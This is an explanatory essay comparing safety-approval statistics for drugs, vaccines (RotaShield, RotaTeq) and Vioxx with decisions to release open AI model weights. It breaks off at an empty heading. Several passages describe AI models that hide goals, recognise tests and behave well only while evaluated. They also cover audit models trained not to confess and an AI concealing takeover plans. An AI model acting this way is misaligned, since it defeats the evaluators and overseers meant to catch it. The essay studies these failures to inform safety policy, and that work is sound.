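# Approving products whose safety cannot be proved: drugs, medical devices and aircraft software as models for releasing AI model weights

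## What approval can and cannot show about rare and hidden failures

Under approval regulation, a government agency requires a product to be tested before anyone may sell or use it, and may reject the product based on the results. Prescription drugs, heart implants and the software that flies airliners all go through this process. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides on drugs and medical devices, and the Federal Aviation Administration decides on aircraft. Both agencies have spent decades deciding whether to allow products into use before anyone knows everything they will do. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar decision when they consider publishing a model for anyone to download.

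Much of the difficulty comes from safety negatives, which are claims that something harmful is absent. No finite number of tests can establish such a claim, but an agency still has to decide whether to approve the product. Before approving a painkiller, for example, an agency wants some confidence that the drug does not cause liver failure. Even if no one in a thousand-patient trial has liver failure, the drug could still cause it in one of every two thousand patients, because a drug with that rate would produce no cases in about 60% of trials that size.

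### The rule of three

A short calculation gives the most that a clean record can show. Suppose that each use of a product does harm with the same probability p, and that one use has no bearing on the next. The chance of n uses in a row without harm is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Now look for the largest p that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule, when n is above 30, to surgeons who claim a series of operations with no deaths or complications.

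| Uses without any harm (n) | Highest harm rate the record leaves open (3/n) | People harmed per million users at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |

Ruling out a rate of harm ten times lower takes ten times as many uses. BMJ (2017) calculated that a trial needs 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a reaction that affects 1 patient in 1,000. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) pointed out that even after no events in n patients, three events in another n patients would be quite possible.

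The 5% is a convention, and an approver who fears a wrong release more than a needless delay should want a stricter threshold. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) derives the threshold from how bad each error would be. If releasing an unsafe AI model is a hundred times worse than delaying a safe one, and the model is initially as likely to be unsafe as safe, the regulator needs at least 915 clean tests for a harm rate of 1 in 100, 9,204 for 1 in 1,000 and 92,097 for 1 in 10,000. These numbers are about three times what the rule of three gives. The paper judges 915 tests to be comfortably within existing practice and 92,097 to be out of reach.

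Some statisticians think the rule of three is too pessimistic because it ignores what people knew before the trial. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, considered a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists inject to make a scan clearer. The old agent caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. The first 167 patients on the new one had none. Under the rule of three, the new agent's rate could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times the old rate, which few radiologists would believe. Winkler and his colleagues instead started with an expectation centred on the old agent's record, updated it with the results from the 167 patients, and got a 95% limit of 0.11%. Nearly all of this improvement comes from long experience with a similar product, so the method helps much less when an approver has no comparable product.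 They also found that several starting assumptions that statisticians regard as neutral led to very different answers when the count of harms was zero.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent and that the tests resemble use, and both assumptions matter more than the choice of threshold. Running a program three thousand times on the same input counts as only one test. For drugs, the tests often don't resemble use. FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) lists among its considerations that doctors may monitor patients less closely after approval than in a trial, and may prescribe the drug to people at higher risk. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes the same mismatch for AI, and adds that tests can miss a failure even when the test questions are a fair sample of real ones. Users may send a model many thousands of times more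 questions than the testers did, so a failure too rare to appear in the test set can turn up in use. The paper proposes measuring how close each test answer came to failing and extrapolating from there. That helps with the difference in scale, but the extrapolation still needs test questions drawn from the same population as the real ones.

### Four ways to fail

How much a clean record is worth depends on why a product fails.

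Some failures, such as a severe allergic reaction that nobody can predict, are rare and random, and every use carries the same small chance of harm. The rule of three applies to these failures, and more testing reliably gives more assurance about them.

Other failures are delayed. A drug that causes cancer after eight years will pass any two-year trial, however many patients it enrolls. The rule of three holds only for harms that appear within the period of observation, so n has to count only the people whom researchers followed for long enough. For drugs that patients take for months or years, that number is small. The standard guideline comes from ICH, the body that aligns the drug rules of the European Union, Japan and the United States. *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995) accepts 100 patients with a full year of treatment. If none of them has a serious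 reaction, ICH concludes that the one-year rate is no greater than 3%, which is the rule of three with n = 100. ICH justifies so small a number partly on the evidence that most adverse reactions to drugs first occur within the first few months.

A third group of failures needs a trigger, such as a second medicine, an uncommon gene or an unusual sequence of commands to a flight computer. For these failures, n includes only the tests in which the trigger was present. If 1% of the patients in a trial of 3,000 have kidney disease, only 30 patients provide evidence about people with that disease, and the trial could miss a harm that affects one in ten of them. If the trial excluded such patients, it provides no evidence about them. Engineers and doctors use the term latent failure for a defect that is present from the start but shows only later or under particular conditions, so the term covers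 both delayed and triggered failures.

A failure is strategic when a system withholds harmful behaviour while it judges that it is being tested. A drug cannot do this because it cannot detect whether it is in a clinical trial, and the statistical methods used in drug approval depend on that. The same assumption is no longer safe for AI systems, and *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) shows how much this matters. The paper starts with a naive argument for safety. Suppose the odds that an AI is malicious are even, and that a malicious one would misbehave on a random 1% of inputs. Each clean test then multiplies the odds of malice by 0.99, and a thousand clean tests bring them below 1 in 20,000. But if a malicious AI would recognise every test and behave well in it, the odds are still even after a thousand clean tests. If it would recognise 98% of the thousand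 tests, only the other twenty carry any information, and they lower the probability of malice from 50% to about 45%.

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the point with a toy world of squares, some of which are lava. During evaluation, guardrails stand beside the lava. An agent that has learned to treat the guardrails as a cue keeps to the safe path while they are there and cuts across the lava once they are gone. Each evaluation it passes is sound evidence of how it behaves with guardrails, but no number of passes can rule out different behavior without them. The rule of three therefore does not cover strategic failure.

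### Approval in two parts

Drug regulators do not claim to have proved that a drug will cause no harm. The FDA holds that all drugs can have adverse effects, so showing that a drug is safe means showing that its benefits outweigh its risks. It accepts more uncertainty about a drug for a serious disease without good treatments than about one for a mild complaint that other drugs already treat, or a preventive medicine that healthy people will take. The FDA says some uncertainty is inevitable when it decides whether to approve a drug, and its first example is how often rare serious reactions occur.

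The judgement draws on evidence from before and after approval. Premarket evidence is everything the maker tested or argued before the product went into use, and it is probably thinner than most patients imagine. ICH anticipates that about 1,500 people in total will have taken a long-term drug before approval, and does not expect trials to characterise harms rarer than 1 in 1,000. In *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026) examined 498 new medicines that the European Union approved between 2011 and 2023, and counted the people who had taken each one before approval. The median was 1,787 for ordinary medicines, 333 for medicines against rare diseases and 9,772 for vaccines. By the rule of three, a harm that never appeared in a trial programme of median size could still affect about 1 in 600 people taking an ordinary medicine,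 1 in 110 taking a rare-disease medicine and 1 in 3,300 receiving a vaccine. The overall median has fallen from around 1,900 people in 2011 to generally under 900 since 2017.

Such numbers are tolerable because of three back-end remedies, which are ways to limit or compensate for harm once a product is in use.

Postmarket surveillance collects reports and data on harms for years after approval. It covers far more people than the original trials, including the older and sicker patients they left out, so it can find rare, delayed and triggered failures that premarket tests missed. However, Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues (2013), in *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines*, point out that doctors will notice and report a strange, rare reaction but not a modest rise in an illness that is common anyway and slow to develop. In their example, about 36 in 10,000 patients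 in the comparison groups had heart attacks, and the diabetes drug rosiglitazone appeared to multiply the odds by 1.43. No single doctor could have seen that increase, and a trial designed to detect it would have needed about 60,000 patients. Researchers found the signal after approval by pooling many studies, and European regulators then suspended the drug.

Recall means withdrawing, repairing or disabling a product that is already in use (for drugs, it is usually called withdrawal). Once a harm is known, a recall stops it, at least for people not yet exposed. Regulators often take a lesser step instead, such as rewriting the label, adding a prominent warning, restricting who may prescribe the drug or ordering a new study. FDA describes withdrawal as rare.

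Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm that a product causes. It compensates injured people, and because makers know they may have to pay, it also gives them a reason to look for faults early.

Regulators treat evidence before approval and monitoring afterward as partial substitutes. Japan accepted as few as 500 patients where others expected about 1,500 because, according to ICH, Japanese law required surveillance after marketing. Bouwman and colleagues found that 82% of the medicines they counted came to market with extra safety-monitoring duties. An agency can approve a product on less evidence if it expects to learn more later and to be able to act on what it learns. By the same logic, an agency that can do nothing after approval should require more evidence before it.

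### Publishing a model's weights

The AI models at issue are mostly language models, programs that produce text and computer code and, increasingly, take actions on a computer. Training sets a model's weights, a very large set of numbers that *Beyond the Binary* (2026) defines as the parameters determining how the model behaves. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

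A developer can share a model by hosting it or by publishing its weights. With hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's machines and users send requests over the internet. The developer can keep records, block a user, repair a fault for everybody at once or switch the model off. In an open-weight release, such as Meta's Llama models or DeepSeek's R1, anyone can download, run and alter the weights. Open release has large benefits, which an approver weighing benefit against risk would have to count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including cheaper research, adaptation to neglected languages, control over sensitive data, and many more outsiders who can examine a model for flaws.

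After an open-weight release, the developer also cannot retrieve or disable the copies. Bengio and his colleagues explain that hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops casual users, but a determined person can still get a copy that somebody stored or posted elsewhere. A developer who finds a fault can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, add that the developer can no longer see how people use the model, and so cannot detect patterns of abuse or trace an incident to its source. Recall is therefore impossible, and surveillance is limited to what outsiders notice and publish. Liability still exists in principle, but Bengio and colleagues call it unclear who should answer for harm when someone has modified the model first.

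### The no-hidden-goals standard

A published model might have a hidden goal, which is an aim that it acquired in training and that its developers neither intended nor have detected. Drugs and aircraft have no similar fault. Developers reward some outputs over others instead of writing a model's aims down directly, and the model may end up pursuing something other than what they meant to reward. A hidden goal that appears only on certain topics is an ordinary triggered failure. If the model also has evaluation awareness, the ability to tell that somebody is testing it, the failure can be strategic. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

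*Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes alignment audits as systematic investigations into whether a seemingly well-behaved model is pursuing hidden objectives. To measure how well audits work, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models for *AuditBench* (2026). They trained each model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty or opposition to AI regulation, and then trained it not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and could submit ten guesses. It named the right behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58% using the best tool, in which a second AI wrote many varied text openings for the model to continue.

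Even if an audit caught 58% of real hidden goals and never raised a false alarm, a clean result would lower the probability of a hidden goal only to about 30%, assuming it started at 50%. Repeating the audit would help less than if the trials were independent, because some secrets are much harder to find than others. Using conversation alone, the investigator identified one behaviour in 60 of 64 runs and another in only 17 of 64. The best tool also lost most of its advantage on models that had learned their behaviour from examples and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confession. The researchers could check the results because somebody had planted these secrets, but nobody has a list of a real model's secrets to check against.

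*Beyond the Binary* proposes that decisions on open release should follow demonstrated safety, in tiers, instead of ideology or precedent. In its strictest form, this would rule out any irrevocable release until hidden goals are shown to be absent. A serious argument for that standard appears in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. It reasons that an AI planning a takeover would avoid alarming its victims until it was ready, so waiting for visible harm before acting would be foolish. The essay does not extend this argument to criminals who use open models for hacking, a danger for which society can wait for the first signs. If the argument is right, surveillance would come too late for the worst strategic failures even where it exists, which strengthens the case for demanding proof before release.

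Not everyone thinks hidden goals are the main danger of open weights. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of open-weight risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than proprietary release does. *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* reports with surprise that, of several AI control researchers asked, most were much less concerned about open models than about those inside the leading laboratories. These views bear on how likely a published model is to have a dangerous hidden goal, and so on how much evidence to demand, but a published model still cannot be recalled.

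The larger problem with the standard is the word "absent". Applied to drugs, it would bar approval until the maker had shown that the drug has no serious side effects. A harm that never appears in a trial programme of 1,500 patients could still occur at a rate of 1 in 500, and a larger programme only lowers that rate. The FDA assumes that all drugs can do harm, so it would have to refuse every drug, including the only treatment for a fatal disease. Airliners would also fail the standard, because a billion hours of flight without a software failure would still be compatible with three failures in the next billion, and Bayesian treatments of failure-free operation do not solve this problem. Taken literally, the standard is even harder to meet for hidden goals, because if a model recognises its tests, more clean results may not reduce the remaining doubt at all. For a developer to be able to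 pass or fail it, the standard would need to replace "absent" with a numerical limit and accept only evidence that would probably have been different if the model had a hidden goal.

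## Rotavirus vaccines: testing for a harm of one in ten thousand

Before Merck could sell its rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, in 2006, it had to produce evidence that the vaccine did not raise the risk of a rare bowel obstruction more than tenfold. It enrolled about 70,000 infants to do so. The obstruction was a concern because an earlier vaccine, RotaShield, had caused it in about 1 of every 10,000 infants who received it, and nobody had established this until RotaShield was in routine use.

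### RotaShield

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in young children. Each year in the late 1990s, it put about 50,000 American children in hospital and killed about 20 of them. Worldwide it killed an estimated 600,000 children a year. These figures come from *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, a July 1999 report by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency.

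FDA licensed RotaShield, a live oral vaccine made by Wyeth, in August 1998. In the trials before licensing, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 controls had intussusception, in which one segment of the bowel folds inside the next and can cut off its own blood supply. If the vaccine had no effect, chance would produce a split at least that uneven nearly 40% of the time. Three of the five vaccinated infants fell ill six or seven days after a dose, which weakly suggested that the vaccine was the cause. Wyeth listed intussusception on the package insert as a possible reaction, and CDC's vaccine advisory committee recommended watching for it.

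Monitoring relied partly on a passive reporting system, which collects reports that doctors, manufacturers and parents choose or are required to submit. By 7 July 1999 it had received 15 reports of intussusception after vaccination with RotaShield. Eight of the infants needed surgery, and one of those eight lost 18 centimetres of bowel. All the infants recovered.

The number of reports proved very little. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses by the start of June, and in New York, before the vaccine, intussusception put 51 of every 100,000 infants in hospital each year. Coincidence alone would therefore produce about 15 cases within a week of a dose:

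1,500,000 × (7/365) × (51/100,000) ≈ 15

The system had received only 11 reports that fitted this description. But passive systems miss many cases, so CDC looked at two other sources. At Kaiser Permanente in Northern California, the age-adjusted rate in the week after a dose was 5.7 times the rate in unvaccinated infants, but this was based on one infant, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 50. Minnesota had a similar rate, based on three infants. CDC considered none of this conclusive, but it recommended pausing vaccination until November, partly because the rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country and better data would arrive before then.

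A larger investigation had already begun on 27 May 1999, after nine cases, according to Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues (2001) in *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine*. It included a case-control study, which compared how many infants with the illness and how many similar infants without it had recently received the vaccine. The odds of intussusception were 21.7 times as high as normal from 3 to 14 days after the first dose, according to a review by Yen, Healy and colleagues (2016), *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*. The usual estimate is 1 extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants, although O'Ryan (2017), in *Rotavirus Vaccines*, gives a range from 1 in 9,474 to 1 in 4,670.

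Wyeth withdrew the vaccine in October 1999. Infants who had received it before July and were still well no longer faced an added risk, according to CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation*. Surveillance and recall worked about as well here as they ever do, because any harm came soon after a dose, so new injuries stopped within weeks once doctors stopped giving the vaccine.

### Counting an excess over a background rate

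With an excess of 1 in 10,000, the 10,054 vaccinated infants in Wyeth's trials would have had about one extra case of intussusception. Because intussusception also occurs naturally, researchers have to compare vaccinated infants with a control group, and random variation in the natural cases can hide a small excess. If it never occurred naturally, that one case would have been strong evidence against the vaccine. By the rule of three, a trial with 30,000 vaccinated infants would then have had a 95% chance of producing at least one case.

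Suppose that each infant has a probability b of a natural case during the observation period, and that the vaccine adds a probability e. With n infants in each group, the vaccinated group should have ne more cases than the control group. The standard deviation of that difference is about √(n(2b + e)). For an 80% chance of detecting the excess with a conventional statistical test, the expected difference has to be about 2.8 standard deviations, which gives

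n ≈ 7.8 × (2b + e) / e²

When b is much larger than e, testing for an excess one-tenth as large takes nearly a hundred times as many infants. The table applies the formula to a natural rate of 50 cases per 100,000 infants a year, for two lengths of observation.

| Extra cases caused by the vaccine | Vaccinated infants needed if the harm never occurs naturally | Infants needed in each group, 14 days of observation | Infants needed in each group, 102 days of observation |
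|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 110,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 3.8 million | 23 million |

A shorter observation period makes a harm much easier to detect because it includes fewer natural cases, but only if the harm occurs within that period. Real study plans involve similar numbers. Hoffman, Abu-Elyazeed and colleagues (2018), in *Safety study of live, oral human rotavirus vaccine*, calculated that they needed 55,700 vaccinated infants and 167,100 others for an 80% chance of detecting a risk 2.5 times the natural one. At their assumed rate, this meant about 2 extra cases per 10,000.

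### The design of REST

Merck was midway through testing RotaTeq when Wyeth withdrew RotaShield. Merck had some reason to expect a better result, because RotaTeq came from a cow virus instead of a monkey virus and caused less fever. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes how Merck designed the Rotavirus Efficacy and Safety Trial (REST), which gave half the infants the vaccine and half a placebo at more than 500 sites in 11 countries. Merck proposed specific criteria for an acceptable result, and FDA's advisory committee approved them unanimously in May 2000, before the first infant enrolled.

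Infants received the first of three doses between 6 and 12 weeks of age, when natural intussusception is uncommon and extra cases are easier to detect. Merck counted cases for 42 days after each dose. Nobody knew how a vaccine would cause the obstruction, and Merck's *RotaTeq™ (Rotavirus Vaccine, Live, Oral, Pentavalent) Advisory Committee Briefing Document* explains that the 42 days covered both leading theories. Cases should appear within a week if the virus inflamed the gut as it multiplied, but might take several weeks if swollen lymph tissue started the folding. Merck also tracked the first 7 days separately, because RotaShield's risk had been highest then.

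After each confirmed case of intussusception, an independent safety board learned whether the infant had received vaccine or placebo. The board could recommend stopping the trial as soon as the vaccinated group had a statistically significant excess of cases within either a week or 42 days of a dose. Merck deliberately did not correct for checking the data repeatedly, which made a false alarm more likely but a missed harm less likely. If no placebo cases had occurred, three cases among vaccinated infants within a week of a dose, or six within 42 days, would have met the threshold.

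A trial that reached its planned end would pass only if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk was no higher than 10. This limit was stricter than it looks because Merck expected few cases. Allowing for overlap between doses, it planned on 102 days of observation per infant, so it expected about 8 cases among 60,000 infants if the vaccine was harmless. With 8 cases, the trial would pass if they were split evenly between the two groups, but fail if five were in the vaccine group. If the trial failed this test, Merck would enrol another 10,000 infants and test again, up to a maximum of 100,000.

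Heyse and colleagues simulated the whole procedure and found that a harmless vaccine would pass 94% of the time. A vaccine that raised the risk sixfold would almost certainly stop the trial early. One with RotaShield's pattern of risk would do so in 85% or 91% of runs, depending on which CDC analysis supplied the pattern. Those percentages are probably too high for a harm of exactly 1 in 10,000, because at REST's assumed natural rate, odds 21.7 times normal for twelve days would mean about 3 extra cases per 10,000.

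Results from the first 60,000 infants did not satisfy the final test, so Merck enrolled 10,000 more. *Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human-bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine* (2006) reported intussusception within 42 days of a dose in 6 of about 34,000 vaccinated infants and 5 of about 34,000 on placebo. After adjustment for the staged design, the relative risk was 1.6, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 6.4. Over a full year, there were 12 cases in the vaccine group and 15 in the placebo group.

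The 42-day counts alone do not exclude a harm as common as RotaShield's, because six cases against five, in groups of this size, are compatible with up to about 2 extra cases per 10,000. The timing of the cases is better evidence, since RotaShield caused most of its harm in the two weeks after the first dose. In REST, no vaccinated infant had intussusception in the 42 days after the first dose, and only one had it within two weeks of any dose. By the rule of three, no cases among 34,000 infants puts the rate after the first dose below about 1 in 11,000. REST therefore only just excluded RotaShield's harm, and could do so only because Merck knew which period to examine.

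Because eleven cases decided the matter, follow-up had to be nearly perfect. Staff contacted every family 7, 14 and 42 days after each dose, and Merck lost track of fewer than 1 infant in 1,000. Tiernan (2006) reports in FDA's medical review, *Clinical Review of New Biologics License Application STN #125122 RotaTeq*, that staff at two sites had falsified follow-up contacts. Merck excluded those sites and a third with unreliable data, 382 infants in all. Tiernan recommended approval, and Merck committed to studying another 44,000 infants after licensing.

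### The smaller excess that REST could not see

GSK's competing vaccine, Rotarix, went through a trial of similar size. Pérez-Schael, Velázquez and colleagues (2006), in *Safety and efficacy of an attenuated vaccine against severe rotavirus gastroenteritis*, enrolled 63,225 infants and also found no excess of intussusception. Even pooling the randomised trials of rotavirus vaccines reveals no excess. *Association Between Rotavirus Vaccination and Risk of Intussusception Among Neonates and Infants* counted 37 cases within a year among vaccinated infants and 37 among controls.

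Both vaccines still cause intussusception in some populations. Some of the clearest evidence came from Australia, where researchers collected 306 confirmed cases from hospital records and compared how often the illness began just after a dose and at other times in the same children. This method needs no separate control group, so a whole country's hospital records can supply far more cases than any trial. Yen and colleagues report that the rate in the week after the first dose was 6.8 times normal for Rotarix and 9.9 times normal for RotaTeq, with about 5.6 extra cases per 100,000 infants over the full course.

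Most studies from other countries that found an excess put it between 1 and 6 per 100,000. Some studies found none, including early American studies of RotaTeq and Hoffman and colleagues' study of 57,931 infants who received Rotarix. The largest American study later put the excess at 1 to 1.5 per 100,000 after the first dose of RotaTeq, and FDA required a change to the label, according to Sentinel Initiative's *FDA approves required revised labeling*. REST was too small to have a realistic chance of detecting such an excess. Among its 34,000 vaccinated infants, an excess of 1.5 per 100,000 would be about half a case, and 6 per 100,000 would be about two.

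This time the vaccines stayed in use, because health authorities judged the benefit much larger than the harm. Yen and colleagues collected estimates for one year's births, followed to the age of five. In Mexico, vaccination would prevent 663 deaths from rotavirus and cause 2 from intussusception. In Brazil it would prevent 640 and cause 3. In the United States, where few children die of either condition, it would prevent about 53,000 hospital stays and cause between 35 and 166.

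### The cost of waiting

By the same arithmetic, withdrawing RotaShield seems to have done more harm than good. A harm of 1 in 10,000 among roughly four million American births a year comes to about 400 cases, compared with 50,000 hospital stays for rotavirus. In trials, the vaccine had prevented nearly all such stays. The withdrawal makes sense only if an injury that a vaccine causes in a healthy infant counts for much more than an illness it prevents, or if officials expected a safer vaccine soon.

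The case for using RotaShield was much stronger in poorer countries. The CDC warned in 1999 that the American decision might not suit places with more rotavirus disease. Many public health experts wanted to evaluate the vaccine there, but according to Yen and colleagues, no evaluation took place because some developing countries were reluctant to test a product that had left the American market. RotaTeq and Rotarix came into wide use only from 2006. Until then, by O'Ryan's account, rotavirus killed about 400,000 children a year, or 1 child in every 293 worldwide.

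That rate means about 34 deaths per 10,000 children. A vaccine that prevented half of them would save 17 lives per 10,000 children vaccinated, while RotaShield would have caused one or two cases of intussusception. Treatment is worse in poor countries. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2013), in *Childhood Intussusception*, found that about 9% of children with the condition in African hospitals died, compared with 0.4% in North America. But even if every affected infant had died, the vaccine would have saved about eight lives for each death it caused.

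Some of these inputs are uncertain. Natural rates of intussusception range from 9 per 100,000 infants in Bangladesh to 328 in part of South Korea, and if a vaccine multiplies the natural risk, it does more harm where that risk is high. RotaShield also would not have reached most of the children who died in those years. Even in 2017, nearly 40% of sub-Saharan Africa had no rotavirus vaccine in its national programmes. But if RotaShield had reached a tenth of the children at risk and worked half the time, it would have prevented about 20,000 deaths a year.

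India later took a different approach with its own vaccine, Rotavac, which it licensed in 2014 after a trial of 6,799 infants, far too few to measure this harm. It then introduced the vaccine in three states while 35 hospitals monitored for intussusception. *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine* (Bhandari, Antony and colleagues, 2020) found no significant excess after more than 490,000 first doses, although its confidence interval still allowed a fourfold rise in the three weeks after a dose. India could accept uncertainty about the risk at the start because it could have stopped giving the vaccine if the hospitals had reported a rise in cases.

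### A harm with a name

Merck could plan REST only because RotaShield had already shown which harm to look for. Intussusception is clearly defined, and a doctor can confirm it by scan, surgery or autopsy. A committee that did not know who had received the vaccine reviewed the 35 cases that investigators reported and confirmed 32. Researchers also knew how often intussusception occurs naturally, which they needed to calculate the size of the trial, and the days after vaccination when the risk was highest.

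There was less evidence about other harms. Merck collected detailed records of side effects from only about 11,700 of the 71,799 infants in its three late-stage trials, according to its briefing document. A harm that nobody has singled out for study can also be hard to interpret when it appears. Hoffman and colleagues found convulsions about twice as often after a first dose of Rotarix as after a polio vaccine, but the excess appeared in only one of their two insurance databases, and they called the result inconclusive.

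An AI developer could borrow REST's design to test for one specific behaviour, such as favouring a particular government, if the model could not recognise the test. The developer would need a definition of the behaviour that independent judges could apply, the rate at which comparable models show it by accident, and an upper limit agreed in advance. A search for any hidden goal has no such definition, so the judges would not know which answers to count.

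## Vioxx: surveillance, withdrawal and lawsuits after approval

RotaShield caused an unusual illness within days of a dose, and doctors began reporting it within months. Merck's painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) caused heart attacks and strokes, which are common among older people anyway. FDA approved the drug on 20 May 1999 and Merck withdrew it on 30 September 2004, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* (Coca, Coca-Asensio and Esteban Bueno, 2022). By then, more than 80 million people had taken it.

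Older anti-inflammatory painkillers, such as ibuprofen and naproxen, can cause stomach ulcers and bleeding. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) cites an estimate of 16,500 American deaths a year from these complications. The older drugs block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain and swelling, while blocking COX-1 harms the stomach and makes blood less likely to clot. Rofecoxib blocks only COX-2, so it should be easier on the stomach. However, COX-2 also produces most of the body's supply of a substance that counters clotting, so there was a biological reason to worry that blocking it could harm the heart.

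### VIGOR

Merck was already enrolling patients in a large trial, VIGOR, when FDA approved rofecoxib. The trial gave 4,047 people with rheumatoid arthritis 50 mg of rofecoxib a day, twice the highest dose FDA had approved for long-term use, and gave 4,029 others a standard dose of naproxen. The median follow-up was nine months. Ulcers, bleeding and similar events affected 56 people on rofecoxib and 121 on naproxen.

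Bombardier and colleagues reported heart attacks only as percentages, 0.4% on rofecoxib and 0.1% on naproxen, and described the difference as a reduction on naproxen. *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005), a notice from the editors of the journal that had published the trial, gives the full count as 20 on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen. Patients on rofecoxib had 16 more heart attacks than those on naproxen and 21 fewer of the most serious stomach events.

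Naproxen hinders clotting, as aspirin does, so it could have prevented some heart attacks, and VIGOR had no placebo group to show which drug caused the difference. But naproxen would have had to prevent four in five heart attacks to account for the whole difference. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (Jüni, Nartey and colleagues, 2004) pooled 11 observational studies of naproxen and found a reduction of about 14%, which would explain less than one of the 16 extra heart attacks.

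Bombardier and colleagues also suggested that the excess heart attacks occurred mostly in a small group of patients. About 4% of those in the trial had a history of heart disease or stroke that called for daily aspirin, which the trial did not allow. These patients had 38% of the heart attacks. The article reported no significant difference between the treatment groups among the remaining patients, but it left out three heart attacks among them, all in the rofecoxib group. Including these raises the rofecoxib count from 9 to 12, against 4 in the comparison group. The difference is still just short of statistical significance, but it gives little reason to think that the remaining patients were safe.

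### The label change and APPROVe

Merck submitted results from the VIGOR trial to FDA in June 2000, and Vioxx's label gained a warning about heart attacks and strokes in April 2002 (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018, *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*). In the meantime, researchers disagreed about how much VIGOR had shown. Mukherjee (2001) reported that heart attacks, strokes and related events were 2.38 times as common on rofecoxib (Vioxx) as on naproxen in VIGOR, and called for more trials. An analysis of 23 trials with more than 28,000 patients found no significant increase in such events over placebo. It covered a little over 14,000 patient-years, or about six months per patient.

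Jüni and colleagues later pooled 18 trials and concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier. In their analysis, by the end of 2000, people on rofecoxib had 2.3 times as many heart attacks as people on other treatments. This evidence came largely from comparisons with naproxen. In the placebo-controlled trials, the relative risk was 1.04, with a confidence interval from 0.34 to 3.12, compatible with either no harm or a tripling of the risk. The evidence available in 2000 was probably strong enough to justify an early warning and a new trial, but the case for withdrawal was less clear. In *Failing the Public Health*, Topol (2004) criticised Merck for dismissing the observational studies and never running a suitable trial of its own.

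APPROVe, the trial that led Merck to withdraw rofecoxib, was designed to test whether three years of the drug would stop bowel polyps from coming back. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reports that 1,287 people took 25 mg a day, the usual maximum for long-term use, and 1,299 took a placebo. An outside safety board recommended stopping the trial about two months early, and Merck withdrew the drug on the day the trial stopped. Heart attacks, strokes and other events caused by blood clots had affected 46 people on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo, a relative risk of 1.92 with a confidence interval from 1.19 to 3.11. Ten people had died in each group.

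| Period of treatment | Rofecoxib: people affected (rate per 100 patient-years) | Placebo: people affected (rate per 100 patient-years) | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 18 months | 22 (1.33) | 20 (1.13) | 1.18 (0.64 to 2.15) |
| Second 18 months | 24 (1.71) | 6 (0.38) | 4.45 (1.77 to 13.32) |
| Whole trial | 46 (1.50) | 26 (0.78) | 1.92 (1.19 to 3.11) |

The evidence that rofecoxib's extra risk was delayed is weak. Bresalier and colleagues concluded that the risk appeared only after about 18 months, in which case no one-year trial could have found it. But they chose the 18-month dividing point after seeing the results, and the event rate on rofecoxib rose only modestly after that point. The gap between the groups opened mainly because the rate on placebo fell by two-thirds, which rofecoxib can't have caused. The results for the first 18 months are also compatible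 with a doubled risk, and Jüni and colleagues found little sign that the risk depended on how long a trial lasted.

A trial before approval could have detected a harm of this size. By the formula used earlier for rotavirus vaccines, a trial needs about 3,400 patient-years in each group to detect an excess of 0.72 events per 100 patient-years above a natural rate of 0.78, which is close to what APPROVe had. Merck would have needed a one-year trial of about 7,000 patients if the harm began early, or a three-year trial the size of APPROVe if it began later. ICH accepts 100 patients treated for a year.

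### Estimates of the excess

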